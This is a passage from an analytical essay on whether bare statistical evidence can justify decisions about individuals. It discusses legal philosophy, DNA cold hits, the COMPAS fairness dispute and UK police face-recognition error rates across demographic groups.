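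Enoch and colleagues instead ask what the court would have believed if the accused had been innocent. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. An honest witness would probably not have named a prisoner who stood by the wall, but the 99% figure would have counted against that prisoner just the same. Similarly, most people would say that someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket does not know it has lost until they check the newspaper, even if the newspaper misprints the winning number one time in a million.

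Requiring sensitive evidence fits the intuition well, but a court that did so might make more mistakes. Enoch and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children, either one that convicts only on evidence philosophers approve of or one that is less likely to convict an innocent person. Enoch and colleagues would choose the more accurate system, and in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* they call the opposite preference a kind of fetishism about knowledge.

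Their own argument against relying on bare statistics is about incentives. A rodeo spectator who knows a court will accept the 50.1% figure as proof has no legal reason to pay, because the evidence against him will be the same whether he pays or not. Ross doubts such cases are common enough to influence anyone, and Chiao points out that most people have moral reasons not to attack a guard. Both replies are weaker when a benefit agency scores every claimant every month. If being honest cannot lower a claimant's score, the screening does little to encourage honesty.

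The philosopher Martin Smith asks whether an error would need explaining. Evidence gives a claim normic support if the evidence being true and the claim false would need more explanation than both being true. If a witness says a prisoner hit the guard and the prisoner did not, something must have gone wrong, such as bad light or a grudge. If the prisoner on trial turns out to be the one in 100 who refused, no such explanation is needed, because one of the prisoners had to be. Unlike Thomson's test, Smith's can be applied before anyone knows who is guilty, and misleading testimony can pass it.

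Ross objects that what needs explaining depends on how much people know. A psychologist who knows how often witnesses make mistakes may find one more mistake unremarkable. Ross also adds two clues to the blue bus case. The bus left marks from a brand of tyre found on 90% of the Blue Bus Company's buses but only 5% of its rival's, and it lost a type of hubcap found on 96% of the company's buses and 2% of the rival's. If the clues are independent, the probability that it was a Blue Bus rises from 75% to about 99.96%. Most people would now make the company pay, although all the evidence is still statistical. Thomson can explain this, because the bus caused the marks and dropped the hubcap. It is harder to explain with Smith's test, since a rival's bus could have had the same tyres and hubcap by chance.

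Sarah Moss, another philosopher, thinks a court should convict only if it knows that the defendant is guilty. According to Chiao, Moss also holds that anyone judging a person must consider whether that person is an exception to the generalisation. The court cannot rule this out in the prison yard case, so it does not know that any particular prisoner is guilty. But nobody can know something false, so a court would break Moss's rule if it held a careful trial and convicted an innocent person because several honest witnesses were mistaken. It is hard to see what else the court should have done. Moss could call the mistake excusable, but judges would still need a rule they could follow using the evidence they have.

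### Does the harm at stake change the evidence needed?

Some philosophers think that a belief about a person needs more support if acting on it could harm them. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that an official who intends to harm someone needs confidence that is resilient as well as high. Confidence is resilient if hardly any new information could bring it below the required level. Greater harms require more resilience, and Jorgensen holds that confidence based on a statistic alone is never resilient enough.

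A clear photograph of the accused prisoner standing by the wall would bring the 99% probability of guilt down almost to zero. But it would do the same to a probability based on an eyewitness's testimony, which most people accept. Resilience is therefore a good reason to look for more evidence, but it doesn't distinguish statistical evidence from eyewitness testimony very well.

Refusing to act can also do serious harm. Ross imagines a pedestrian who can no longer work after being hit by a bus. One company runs the only regular service on the route, and just one bus in 10,000 there belongs to a private individual. Ross would make the company pay. British courts faced a real version of this problem when workers fell ill after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could show whose fibres had caused the disease, so the courts accepted statistics about exposure and risk. Because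 all the employers had been negligent, this result is easier to accept than convicting a prisoner who may have done nothing wrong.

### The case for trusting the number

Chiao doubts that there is a general objection to statistical evidence. A witness's testimony is useful only because people usually recognise what they see, which is also a generalisation. Chiao compares a judge who defers to a risk score based on age, sex and the alleged offence with one who detains a defendant after noticing a drug problem and no steady job. The second judge also relies on beliefs about how such people behave, but those beliefs are untested.

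American courts use statistics more often than the invented cases suggest. They accept consumer surveys in trademark disputes and statistical evidence in some discrimination and mass-injury cases. People sometimes criticise courts for refusing to rely on statistics. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man on death row in Georgia presented figures showing that killers of white victims were far more likely to receive a death sentence than killers of Black victims. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four because the figures did not show that any official had discriminated against McCleskey personally.

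If the state prosecuted all 100 prisoners in the yard, convicting everyone would punish 99 guilty people and one innocent person, while acquitting everyone would free the 99 guilty people. By the cost formula, convicting is better unless a false conviction is more than 99 times as bad as a false acquittal. Someone who accepts Blackstone's ratio of ten to one should therefore convict. Anyone who refuses must either accept a ratio above 99 to one, such as Maimonides's thousand to one, or think that something besides the number of errors matters.

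Error rates can explain some of the discomfort. Convicting everyone who was in the yard has a precision of 99% but a false positive rate of 100%, because it convicts the only innocent prisoner. Making every spectator at the rodeo pay also has a false positive rate of 100%. So does blaming the Blue Bus Company for every unidentified accident, since it would then pay for all the accidents its rivals caused. Chiao suggests that the prison yard case troubles people because the court seems to make no effort to find the innocent prisoner.

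However, the false positive rate depends on whom the court counts as a suspect. Chiao imagines that 9,900 people in the nearby town were also under suspicion. The rule would then clear all of them and convict one of 9,901 innocent people, a false positive rate of about 0.01%. The prisoner who refused would be no better off. Chiao accepts that clearing people nobody really suspected does not make a rule acceptable.

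### Cold-hit DNA matches

In a cold-hit case, police search a database for a DNA profile found at a crime scene and have no other evidence against the person it matches. The English Court of Appeal once held that DNA alone was not enough to convict, but later held that no principle prevents a jury from considering a case that depends on DNA alone. Kotsoglou regards the law as unsettled.

A forensic expert usually reports how rare the profile is, which is different from the probability that the suspect is innocent. Schmidt and colleagues cite an example by the legal scholar Andrea Roth. If one person in 180 million has a given profile and any of California's 18 million men could have committed the crime, a matching man is only about 91% likely to be the source.

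In 2012, police in California arrested Martell Chubbs for a murder committed in 1977. One laboratory estimated that one Black person in 10,000 would match the DNA from the scene. The program TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if Chubbs was the source than if an unrelated Black person was. Schmidt and colleagues treat the roughly 800,000 Black men in California at the time as the possible sources. Using the program's figure, they calculate that Chubbs was more than 99.9999999999% likely to be the source. With the laboratory's figure, about 80 other men would be expected to match by chance, so the probability would be only about 1%. The program's code was a trade secret. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, so no jury decided whether the match was enough.

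If the stronger figure is right, most people would convict, and theories of individualised evidence have difficulty explaining why. On Thomson's account, the match is individualised because leaving DNA at the scene would have caused it. But the weaker match has the same causal link, so that link cannot explain why only the stronger one seems sufficient. Sensitivity cannot explain the difference either, because an innocent man would probably not have matched even a profile that one person in 10,000 shares. For Smith and Moss, a match looks uncomfortably like a lottery ticket, because two people could share such a rare profile by extraordinary coincidence without anything having gone wrong. Resilience explains the verdict better, since only overwhelming evidence could outweigh so strong a match, but here the resilience comes mainly from the size of the probability.

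The stronger match easily meets the threshold for conviction under Chiao's approach. If that threshold is 95%, a match that leaves the suspect 95% likely to be the source also meets it, but many people would hesitate to convict on that alone.

Schmidt and colleagues try to reconcile Smith's test with DNA evidence. They argue that a conclusion has normic support if it is the best explanation of the evidence. If Chubbs left the DNA, one fact explains both the profile at the scene and the matching profile in the database. If somebody else left it, the two profiles have separate causes and match by an enormous coincidence. When the probability is only 95%, a chance match is not much of a coincidence, so they conclude that the evidence is not individualised.

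They deny that their test reduces to a high probability. A lottery ticket may be almost certain to lose, but its losing would not explain the odds. That is a fair reply, but they also admit that they have no exact figure for how unlikely a coincidence must be. A court would need a plausible causal route from the suspect to the evidence, and it would also need a very low chance that the evidence arose some other way, which is a requirement about probability.

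### Is a classifier's score bare statistical evidence?

Holm thinks the scores of most decision-making software are bare statistics. A loan applicant's score shows how often people with the same recorded features repay. Holm compares this to telling a court that the accused was in a yard where 99 of 100 prisoners joined an attack.

Holm argues against acting on such scores alone. On this view, people merit a benefit or burden because of some fact about them, such as whether they will repay a loan, so the decision-maker should be justified in believing that the fact is true of this person. Statistics alone can justify betting that it is true, but not believing it.

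A high probability that someone did wrong is not always enough to justify blaming them. The philosopher Lara Buchak imagines that a phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were sitting, and that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Jake is about 91% likely to be the thief, but it would be wrong to blame him on that evidence. It would also be odd to blame him 91% as much as a proven thief. Once people believe someone committed a theft, how much they blame that person depends on how bad the theft was.

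The argument is less convincing when nobody is being blamed. Holm gives the example of Harry, a diabetic whose eye scan gets a low risk score, so a clinic asks him to come back in a year instead of sending him to a specialist. Holm finds it hard to accept that this kind of screening is wrong, and concludes that relying on bare statistics always counts against a procedure, but that accuracy and fairness may outweigh this. The clinic could also decide that patients merit a specialist if their risk is high enough, and the score would then be direct evidence of whether they do. An agency cannot do the same with fraud, because someone with a high risk of fraud may not have committed it.

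Harry's scan also differs from a loan applicant's age. Eye disease damages the retina, and the scan shows that damage, so Thomson would probably count it as individualised evidence. Schmidt and colleagues draw this kind of distinction between programs, accepting TrueAllele's output when the probability is extreme but not COMPAS's predictions of reoffending.

Schmidt and colleagues use the example of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison partly because of a high COMPAS score. Loomis argued that the score described people with similar records, not him. The state's Supreme Court agreed that the software worked this way but upheld the sentence because the judge had other information. Schmidt and colleagues would allow a prediction from, for example, a mother who has watched her son take harder drugs and get into more trouble with the police for years. If the son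 suddenly stopped offending, people would want an explanation, but they wouldn't need a special one if someone with a high COMPAS score stayed out of trouble.

Chiao would presumably answer that the mother's prediction also relies on what usually happens to people like her son. She knows more about him than the software does, but a program with the same information might predict better than she could. Schmidt and colleagues accept that software could in principle make individualised predictions.

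### Treating people as individuals

People often complain that a score fails to treat them as individuals. Jorgensen interprets this as a demand for a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law, rather than for more personalised decisions, since software can tailor a criminal sentence to far more facts than a judge can. Crimes by some members of a group do not justify imposing extra burdens on the others, even if this makes the public safer on average.

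For Jorgensen, a fact about someone may be used as a predictor in criminal law only if it meets three conditions:

- People can deliberately control it.
- The public knows that officials use it, and roughly how.
- Any unavoidable extra burden is outweighed by benefits to the people who bear it.

These conditions exclude age and sex, which nobody can choose, and neighbourhood and income, which poor people can rarely change. Jorgensen is more open to using algorithms against white-collar crime, because each offence has more victims and the people under extra scrutiny are usually well off.

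One worry is that criminals will avoid any predictor the public knows about. Jorgensen replies that this can be useful. If police openly watch for large purchases of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, people who avoid buying it will also find it harder to make bombs. Secrecy helps only when the predictor is weakly connected to the crime, and such a predictor is a poor reason to burden anyone.

Jorgensen's conditions may leave few useful facts for making predictions. Jorgensen cites research in which a formula using only date of birth and number of past convictions predicted re-arrest better than COMPAS, which uses up to 137 facts about each person. Jorgensen admits that without the facts these conditions forbid, predictions may not be accurate enough to justify their use.

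Chiao thinks that treating people as individuals also conflicts with treating like cases alike, because to treat like cases alike, a court must decide which features of a case matter and ignore the rest. In *United States v. Shonubi*, Charles Shonubi's sentence for smuggling heroin depended on how much he had brought in over eight trips, but officials had weighed only the last load. Prosecutors estimated the rest from seizures from other couriers at the same airport, but the appeals court required evidence specific to Shonubi. Judge Jack Weinstein complied but wrote that the requirement had no legal basis.

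Chiao sees the estimate as ordinary legal reasoning, because judges compare each sentence with earlier ones. But judges normally compare cases to decide how much punishment a known act deserves, whereas in *Shonubi* the comparison was supposed to establish what the defendant had done.

### A face match, a fraud score and a forecast

The face match in Robert Dillon's case compared his own face with a picture of the suspect, so it was not bare statistical evidence in the ordinary sense. Thomson's causal link existed only if Dillon was the man in the restaurant, because then his presence would have caused the picture and the match. Dillon says he was never there, and the sergeant who ran the search could not have known whether that was true.

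Schmidt and colleagues think face recognition raises similar issues to DNA comparison. By their reasoning, the match would be individualised only if finding a lookalike were an extreme coincidence. If one face in a million resembled the suspect as closely as Dillon's did, a database of 38.5 million would contain about 38 such faces. The 93% similarity score did not rule this out, so Chiao would also have reason to reject the match as grounds for arrest. Comparing a clear picture with one person's passport photograph could provide much stronger evidence.

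A fraud score built only from postcode and age is the clearest case of bare statistical evidence. A claimant's fraud does not cause their age, and an honest claimant gets the same score as a dishonest neighbour born in the same year. Nobody would need a special explanation if a high-scoring claimant turned out to be honest. Thomson, Enoch and colleagues, Smith, Moss and Jorgensen would all have reason to object to a finding of fraud on this evidence.

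Chiao's approach would usually lead to the same result, because such scores rarely give a high probability. If 1% of all claimants commit fraud and the rate is five times as high among young people in one postcode, 95% of that group are still honest. The two sides disagree about smaller burdens, such as checks. Under the formula that weighs the harms of the two errors, the agency could check everyone in the group if an unnecessary check was less than a nineteenth as bad as a missed fraud. Jorgensen's conditions, if they apply to benefit checks, would rule this out unless the checks also benefited the honest people checked.

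A score built from a claimant's own conduct avoids some of these objections but may be less accurate. HMRC's data consisted of individual travel records, but most of the 2025 suspensions were wrong.

The accounts differ most over predictions of future crime. A future crime cannot have caused the evidence, but Thomson would accept evidence of something that might cause the crime, such as a threat or a plan. Jorgensen, like Schmidt and colleagues, objects to a score that people cannot improve by behaving well. Someone whose age and neighbourhood keep them in the high-risk group has less reason to reform.

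Chiao replies that a bail hearing is about risk. The judge has to decide whether the defendant is unusually likely to flee or offend, not whether they will, and can answer that question directly from a reliable statistic. This argument is persuasive for a short precaution, which Ross would also treat differently from blame, but much less so for Loomis's sentence, because extra years in prison are a punishment.

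Accuracy is a problem whether or not statistics are the right kind of evidence. An audit that Jorgensen cites found that only 20% of the people COMPAS labelled highly likely to be re-arrested for violence actually were. A judge could more easily use that figure to justify supervision than detention.

### Can an error rate be low enough?

If the objection to bare statistics is right, some decisions have no acceptable false positive rate. An agency that declared people guilty of fraud because of their age and postcode would wrong them even if its false positive rate were 0.01%. More data of the same kind would not help, because the agency would need evidence about what each person did. If the objection is wrong, the agency only has to know how often it makes each kind of error and how much harm each kind does.

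The objection is strongest when a decision blames someone. Ross argues that a guilty verdict should rest on evidence that would lead the community to believe the person is guilty, and from a statistic alone, people usually conclude only that guilt is likely. The same reasoning applies to a ban for cheating or a published finding of fraud, but it hardly applies to a letter asking for documents or an invitation to a medical test. Ross would sometimes accept statistics as grounds for compensation, because the injured person may otherwise get nothing.

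A regulator who accepts the objection would therefore have to check what information a system uses as well as how often it is wrong. Setting C in the invented benefit agency rarely flags an honest claimant, but its error rates do not show whether it flags people for submitting false documents or for where they live.

Even a regulator who rejects the objection should be careful about an error rate averaged over everyone the system screens. Suppose 40 of the agency's claimants live in one building and 36 of them are committing fraud. If the agency stops the benefits of everyone in the building, its precision is 90%. It wrongly flags only four of its 99,000 honest claimants, a false positive rate of 0.004%, but an honest person who lives in the building has a 100% chance of losing their benefits.

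## Should every group face the same rate of false positives?

An average error rate can also hide differences between large groups, such as men and women or Black and white people. The best-known argument about this is over COMPAS, the software that predicts reoffending.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica took the risk scores that the COMPAS software had given to roughly ten thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether they were arrested again over the next two years. The scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 or above as high risk. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) reports that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (44.9%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%) as high risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low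 risk. COMPAS therefore overestimated risk more often for Black defendants and underestimated it more often for white defendants, and ProPublica called the software biased.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend (Huq 2019, *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*). ProPublica's own figures are consistent with this. They imply that the high-risk label was right about 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% of the time for white defendants, so a judge had no reason to trust it less when the defendant was Black.

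### Why both sides could be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2016 that the measures the two sides relied on are tied together. With b for the base rate,

false positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate.

The formula comes from counting the wrong flags. In a group of N people, the number correctly flagged is b·N multiplied by the true positive rate. Multiplying that number by (1 − precision) / precision, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones, gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − b)·N people who should not be flagged gives the false positive rate.

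Suppose a classifier has a precision of 80% and a true positive rate of 60% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 50% in one group and 20% in the other.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Should be flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 75 | 30 |
| Should not be flagged | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the system catches the same share of the guilty in each, yet an innocent person is four times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate. Lowering that group's false positive rate from 15% to 3.75% at the same precision would mean catching only 15% of its guilty members. The designers could instead let the other group's rate rise to 15%. If they still caught 60% of that group's guilty members, they would wrongly flag 120 of its innocent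 members instead of 30, and innocent people in the first group would be just as likely to be flagged as before. Precision, the share of the guilty caught and the false positive rate can all be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal too, unless the system flags nobody guilty or nobody innocent.

In Broward County police re-arrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones. Long states that when base rates differ like this, and scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, the group with the higher base rate will have the higher false positive rate. This is usually true, but not always. Suppose the threshold is 50%. In one group everyone has a 40% risk, so the system flags nobody and the false positive rate is zero. In the other, a quarter of the people have an 80% risk and the rest have none. That group's base rate is 20%, but its false positive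 rate is 6.25%. The gap in false positive rates therefore depends on how the scores are spread within each group as well as on the base rates.

A higher base rate does not by itself make an innocent person more likely to be flagged. In the benefit agency example, Setting A flagged 1% of honest claimants however common fraud was, and only its precision changed. If a calibrated system wrongly flags innocent people in one group more often, their data must look more like that of guilty people. COMPAS does not use race. According to Long, it probably relies on age, sex, the current charge and past offences, so the Black defendants who did not reoffend had records that looked more like those of people who did. Much of the disagreement about fairness is about whether it matters why their records looked that way.

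### Long's case against equal rates

Long, a philosopher, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves, using the example of a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs she gives are correct. She gives 10 Bs in Section 1, two of them wrongly, so 10% of the papers that deserve an A get a B. She gives 20 Bs in Section 2, four of them wrongly, so 40% of the papers that deserve an A get a B.

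Filbert, a student in Section 2 who wrongly got a B, complains that his risk of this error would have been a quarter as high in Section 1. Long thinks he is mistaken, because the teacher would have given his paper the same mark in either section. Filbert can complain about the error, but he has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, and without one he can't complain that the marking was unfair to his section. If the teacher marked Section 1 a little more harshly, so that only 75% of its Bs were right, Filbert would be better off in Section 2, even though it would still have the higher false positive rate.

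Equalising the rates can also hurt the group it is meant to help. Long imagines an agency that uses COMPAS scores to give money to people at high risk of re-arrest. Among defendants who were not going to be re-arrested, the software would again wrongly select a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants. To equalise the rates, the agency would have to require a higher score from Black defendants before paying them.

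Long does think some differences are unfair. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of re-arrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and judges detained everyone who scored 8. A detained Black defendant with that score would have a 40% chance of being a false positive, twice that of a white defendant. The judges would in effect be using a lower probability threshold for Black defendants. COMPAS may have had a similar problem, because judges want to know who will commit crimes, but the software predicts whom police will arrest. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the score overstates their risk of offending, even if it predicts arrests perfectly.

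Long also accepts different thresholds for different groups if errors harm some groups more than others. Needless detention may be worse for Black defendants and their communities, and the harm may grow as more people from the same place are locked up. By the cost formula, this extra harm would justify requiring a higher probability before detaining Black defendants, even if false positive rates were equal across groups.

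### The case for sharing the risk equally

Many people still feel that an innocent Black defendant and an innocent white one should run the same risk of being jailed by mistake. Some machine learning researchers call a version of this idea "equality of opportunity". Long traces the idea's appeal to cases without uncertainty. For example, if 150 people are short enough for a caving trip but there are only 120 places, the organisers should give everyone the same 20% chance of being left out, whatever their sex. But a judge does not know which defendants are innocent, so cannot hold a lottery among them.

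That reply shows why judges cannot equalise the risk directly, but innocent people may still have a stake in how a system distributes it. Filbert's argument works because his paper stays the same when he imagines moving to Section 1. If a Black defendant imagines having been white, his record may not stay the same, because some of the arrests on it might never have happened. He could then have a reason to prefer the other group, and Long's argument would not apply to him.

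The law professor Deborah Hellman defends the importance of error rates in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Hellman argues that calibration concerns what officials should believe about a person, whereas fairness is about how they treat people. The number of wrong flags officials accept to avoid a miss reflects how much each kind of mistake matters to them. If that balance differs between groups, Hellman takes it as a sign, though not proof, that officials are treating one group unfairly. The balance differed in Broward County, where ProPublica's figures imply about 0.65 misses for every wrong flag among Black defendants and about 1.3 among white defendants.

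Different error ratios are not a very reliable sign that decision-makers care less about one group, because, as DeKay showed, a single probability threshold can produce very different ratios in different groups of defendants. The ratios in Broward County could therefore have differed without anyone caring less about Black defendants. In other work, Hellman makes a stronger argument that decision-makers have a reason not to compound an earlier injustice. If unfair policing gave someone a longer record and a judge then detains them because of that record, the detention adds to the harm the policing did. An agency could accept this argument without wanting equal rates everywhere. It would look for the cause of a gap and correct for it where the cause was an injustice.

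Huq, also a law professor, thinks false positive rates are the wrong measure of racial equity in criminal justice. He would judge an algorithm by its long-term effect on racial stratification, especially the net burden it places on a racial minority. Detention also harms families, and Huq points to the children of prisoners, who are disproportionately from minorities. A false positive rate leaves out most of this harm, because a child is separated from a jailed father whether or not the prediction was right.

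By Huq's test, it would also be wrong to equalise the rates by flagging more innocent white people, because this would do nothing for Black defendants. But the test is hard to apply. A county can count its false positives within two years, but it would struggle to measure how its bail software had affected racial inequality over twenty. The rates are therefore still worth publishing, as long as nobody treats equal rates as proof that a system is fair.

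### A system that works worse on some people

All of these arguments against equal rates depend on a score meaning the same thing for everyone. Sometimes it doesn't, because the system is worse at telling people apart in one group. A higher base rate then doesn't explain that group's higher rate of false positives, and Filbert would have every reason to wish he were in the other group.

Face matching is the clearest example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tests commercial software, and *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between demographic groups remained in the September results. Even very accurate software can have large gaps. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells such software, cites a finding about the system that led the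 rankings in March 2025. Its false positive rate was 358 times as high among women over 65 from West Africa as among men from Eastern Europe between 35 and 50.

British police found a gap of this kind in a system they were already using. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and officers run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces that score above a threshold. Wilding and Milmo found, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, that many of the people in the database have never been charged.

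### How the laboratory tested it

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software, which is from the company Cognitec. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. Researchers took photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras and the rest young police cadets, and searched for their faces in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database held another photograph of the volunteer, so there was a correct match to find. In 3,914 searches it did not, so any match the software returned was false.

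The laboratory's false positive rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned someone anyway. It counts searches, whereas the rate in the earlier examples counts people. A false match puts the person in the database whose face comes up at risk, not the volunteer in the picture. That person is usually of the same sex and ethnic group as the volunteer. The table gives the laboratory's results as percentages of searches.

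| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found, all subjects | 91.9 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| False match, all subjects | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 32.6 |
| False match, white subjects | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 11.6 |
| False match, Asian subjects | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 18.6 | 43.7 |
| False match, Black subjects | 0.0 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 23.7 | 51.0 |
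| False match, Black men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 26.8 |
| False match, Black women | 0.0 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the overall false match rate was 2.7%, but few people faced a rate close to that. A search for a white person returned a false match 0.04% of the time, and a search for a Black woman did so 9.9% of the time. The rate for Black subjects as a whole was 5.5%, but for Black men it was 0.4%. Rates also differed by age, from 5.2% for people in their twenties to 0.1% for those over 41.

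Different base rates cannot explain these gaps between groups. Each search was for someone who was not in the database, so the correct number of matches was zero for every group, and the database contained about as many faces from each. The exact multiples are less certain, because the standard error of the rate for white people is as large as the rate itself. Their true rate could be several times higher, though still far below the others.

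The laboratory also estimated which groups would be wrongly matched if police searched for suspects in proportion to recent arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be 9% of the wrong top matches, although they made up about 1% of the arrests. White men would be 29%, although they made up about 69% of the arrests. Some of that imbalance comes from the test database, which contained far more Black women than a real one would. But with the same database and no threshold, Black women would be 4% of the wrong top matches and White men 47%, so the threshold made the imbalance worse. The threshold also reduced the number of wrong matches in every group.

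### The threshold that lasted a month

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition technology was biased, more than a year before the public did. According to internal documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The change also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now produced results of little use, and the council reversed the change the following month.

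Whether the forces had a good case depends on how many of the lost matches were right, which the figures reported by Wilding and Boffey don't show. The laboratory's results allow a rough guess if we assume that the higher threshold was 0.9 and that real pictures were as clear as the test pictures. Police would then still have found 92% of the suspects who were in the database. If those suspects accounted for all of the 14% of searches that still produced a match, only about 15% of searches were for someone in the database, and nearly all the lost matches were wrong. But the volunteers' photographs were sharp and well framed, while police often work with poor footage, on which even the right person may score low, so the higher threshold may well have lost police some real leads.

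Even if one in ten of the lost matches was right, restoring the lower threshold would be worthwhile only if a wrong lead was less than a ninth as bad as a missed one. That is plausible if an officer rejects most wrong faces at a glance, but much less so if the police visit the person matched. The council could have checked a sample of the lost matches before deciding, but that would not have settled why Black women should bear so much of the risk.

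The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office has disclosed that, at the police setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. Based on the laboratory's table, that rate implies a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large. Most searches still return at least one face, 74% of them in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp's account of a police inspectorate report. By the same account, the inspectorate also criticised some officers for relying too heavily on matches.

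The Home Office published the laboratory's results in December 2025. It said that the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", that trained staff check every match, and that police had reissued their guidance. It also asked the inspectorate to investigate. According to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data protection regulator had heard about the bias only the week before and was disappointed that nobody had mentioned it earlier in their regular meetings. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

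The Home Office had by then bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Within a range of thresholds, the new software found every volunteer who was in the database and returned nobody for those who weren't. Outside that range, gaps appeared between groups. When the threshold was strict enough that the software missed 5% of the people it should have found, it found 97.4% of Asian subjects, 95.2% of white subjects and 92.5% of Black subjects.

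The result is impressive but covers only 60 Black women. By the formula given earlier for testing a cap, zero errors among 60 people cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a problem affecting up to about 5% of such women. Poor footage could also push scores outside the range in which the software was perfect. The Home Office expected to trial the new software in early 2026. In November 2026, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it described the software as "without bias" and said forces could adopt it from 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned that the old software was biased.

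### Who pays for each remedy

Raising the threshold for everyone most helps the people whom the system most often misidentifies. In the laboratory's test, moving from 0.8 to 0.85 cut false matches for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2% of searches, while the share of people correctly found fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%. The missed matches hurt victims of crimes that police then fail to solve, and other people whom an unidentified offender goes on to harm. A very high threshold also creates a gap between groups in correct matches. At 0.9 there were no false matches in any group, but the software found 98% of the Asian subjects it should have found, 91% of the white subjects and 87% of the Black subjects. Police would therefore be less likely to identify a Black suspect, which would be worse for the victims of those suspects.

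Police could instead require a higher score only for groups that the software confuses more often. Long opposes changing thresholds merely to equalise false positive rates, but the same reasoning supports this policy. If a score of 0.8 is weaker evidence against a Black woman than against a white man, a single threshold means a different standard of proof for each of them, and separate thresholds could make the standard equal. Forces could base the threshold on the sex and ethnicity recorded for the person in the database, so nobody would have to guess the ethnicity of a blurred face.

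If thresholds differ by group, it is hard to decide how finely to divide people. A single threshold for all Black people would be far too crude, given the difference between men and women, and young people would need their own thresholds as well. An official rule that uses race would also invite legal challenges, even if its purpose was to protect people. In this case, using 0.85 for Black and Asian subjects and 0.8 for white subjects would have found 98.7% of the white subjects who were in the database, compared with 96.9% at 0.85. Since the gain is less than two percentage points, one threshold of 0.85 for everyone seems better. Separate thresholds would be more attractive if one group needed a very high threshold and the system would miss many people in other groups by applying it to everyone.

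A better system is the only remedy that can reduce both kinds of error for everyone, but it takes time and taxpayers pay for it. While police waited for the new software, they could have kept the higher threshold for ordinary crimes and used the lower one only for the most serious, where a missed match does the most harm. Instead, they restored the lower threshold for all searches, which left the people in the database to bear more false matches during the delay.

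The remaining choice is to stop using the system. The ICO's *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live face recognition cameras after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. Long thinks that abandoning a procedure is sometimes the fairest course, and says this is probably true of most detention before trial. Police would lose a lot if they stopped using the software to search the Police National Database. Home Office tests in 2022 found that an upgrade had multiplied the number of correct matches by seven, and police also use the searches to identify missing and dead people. But a pause would give the police and the Home Office a strong reason to replace the software quickly, because they would miss it every day. The people it wrongly matches can't apply the same pressure, since most of them will never find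 out that their photograph came up.

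## What does a measured error rate mean when millions are screened?

The National Physical Laboratory also tested the live cameras that police in London and South Wales use to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, estimates that the software wrongly flags about one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist holds 10,000 photographs and the score threshold is 0.6.

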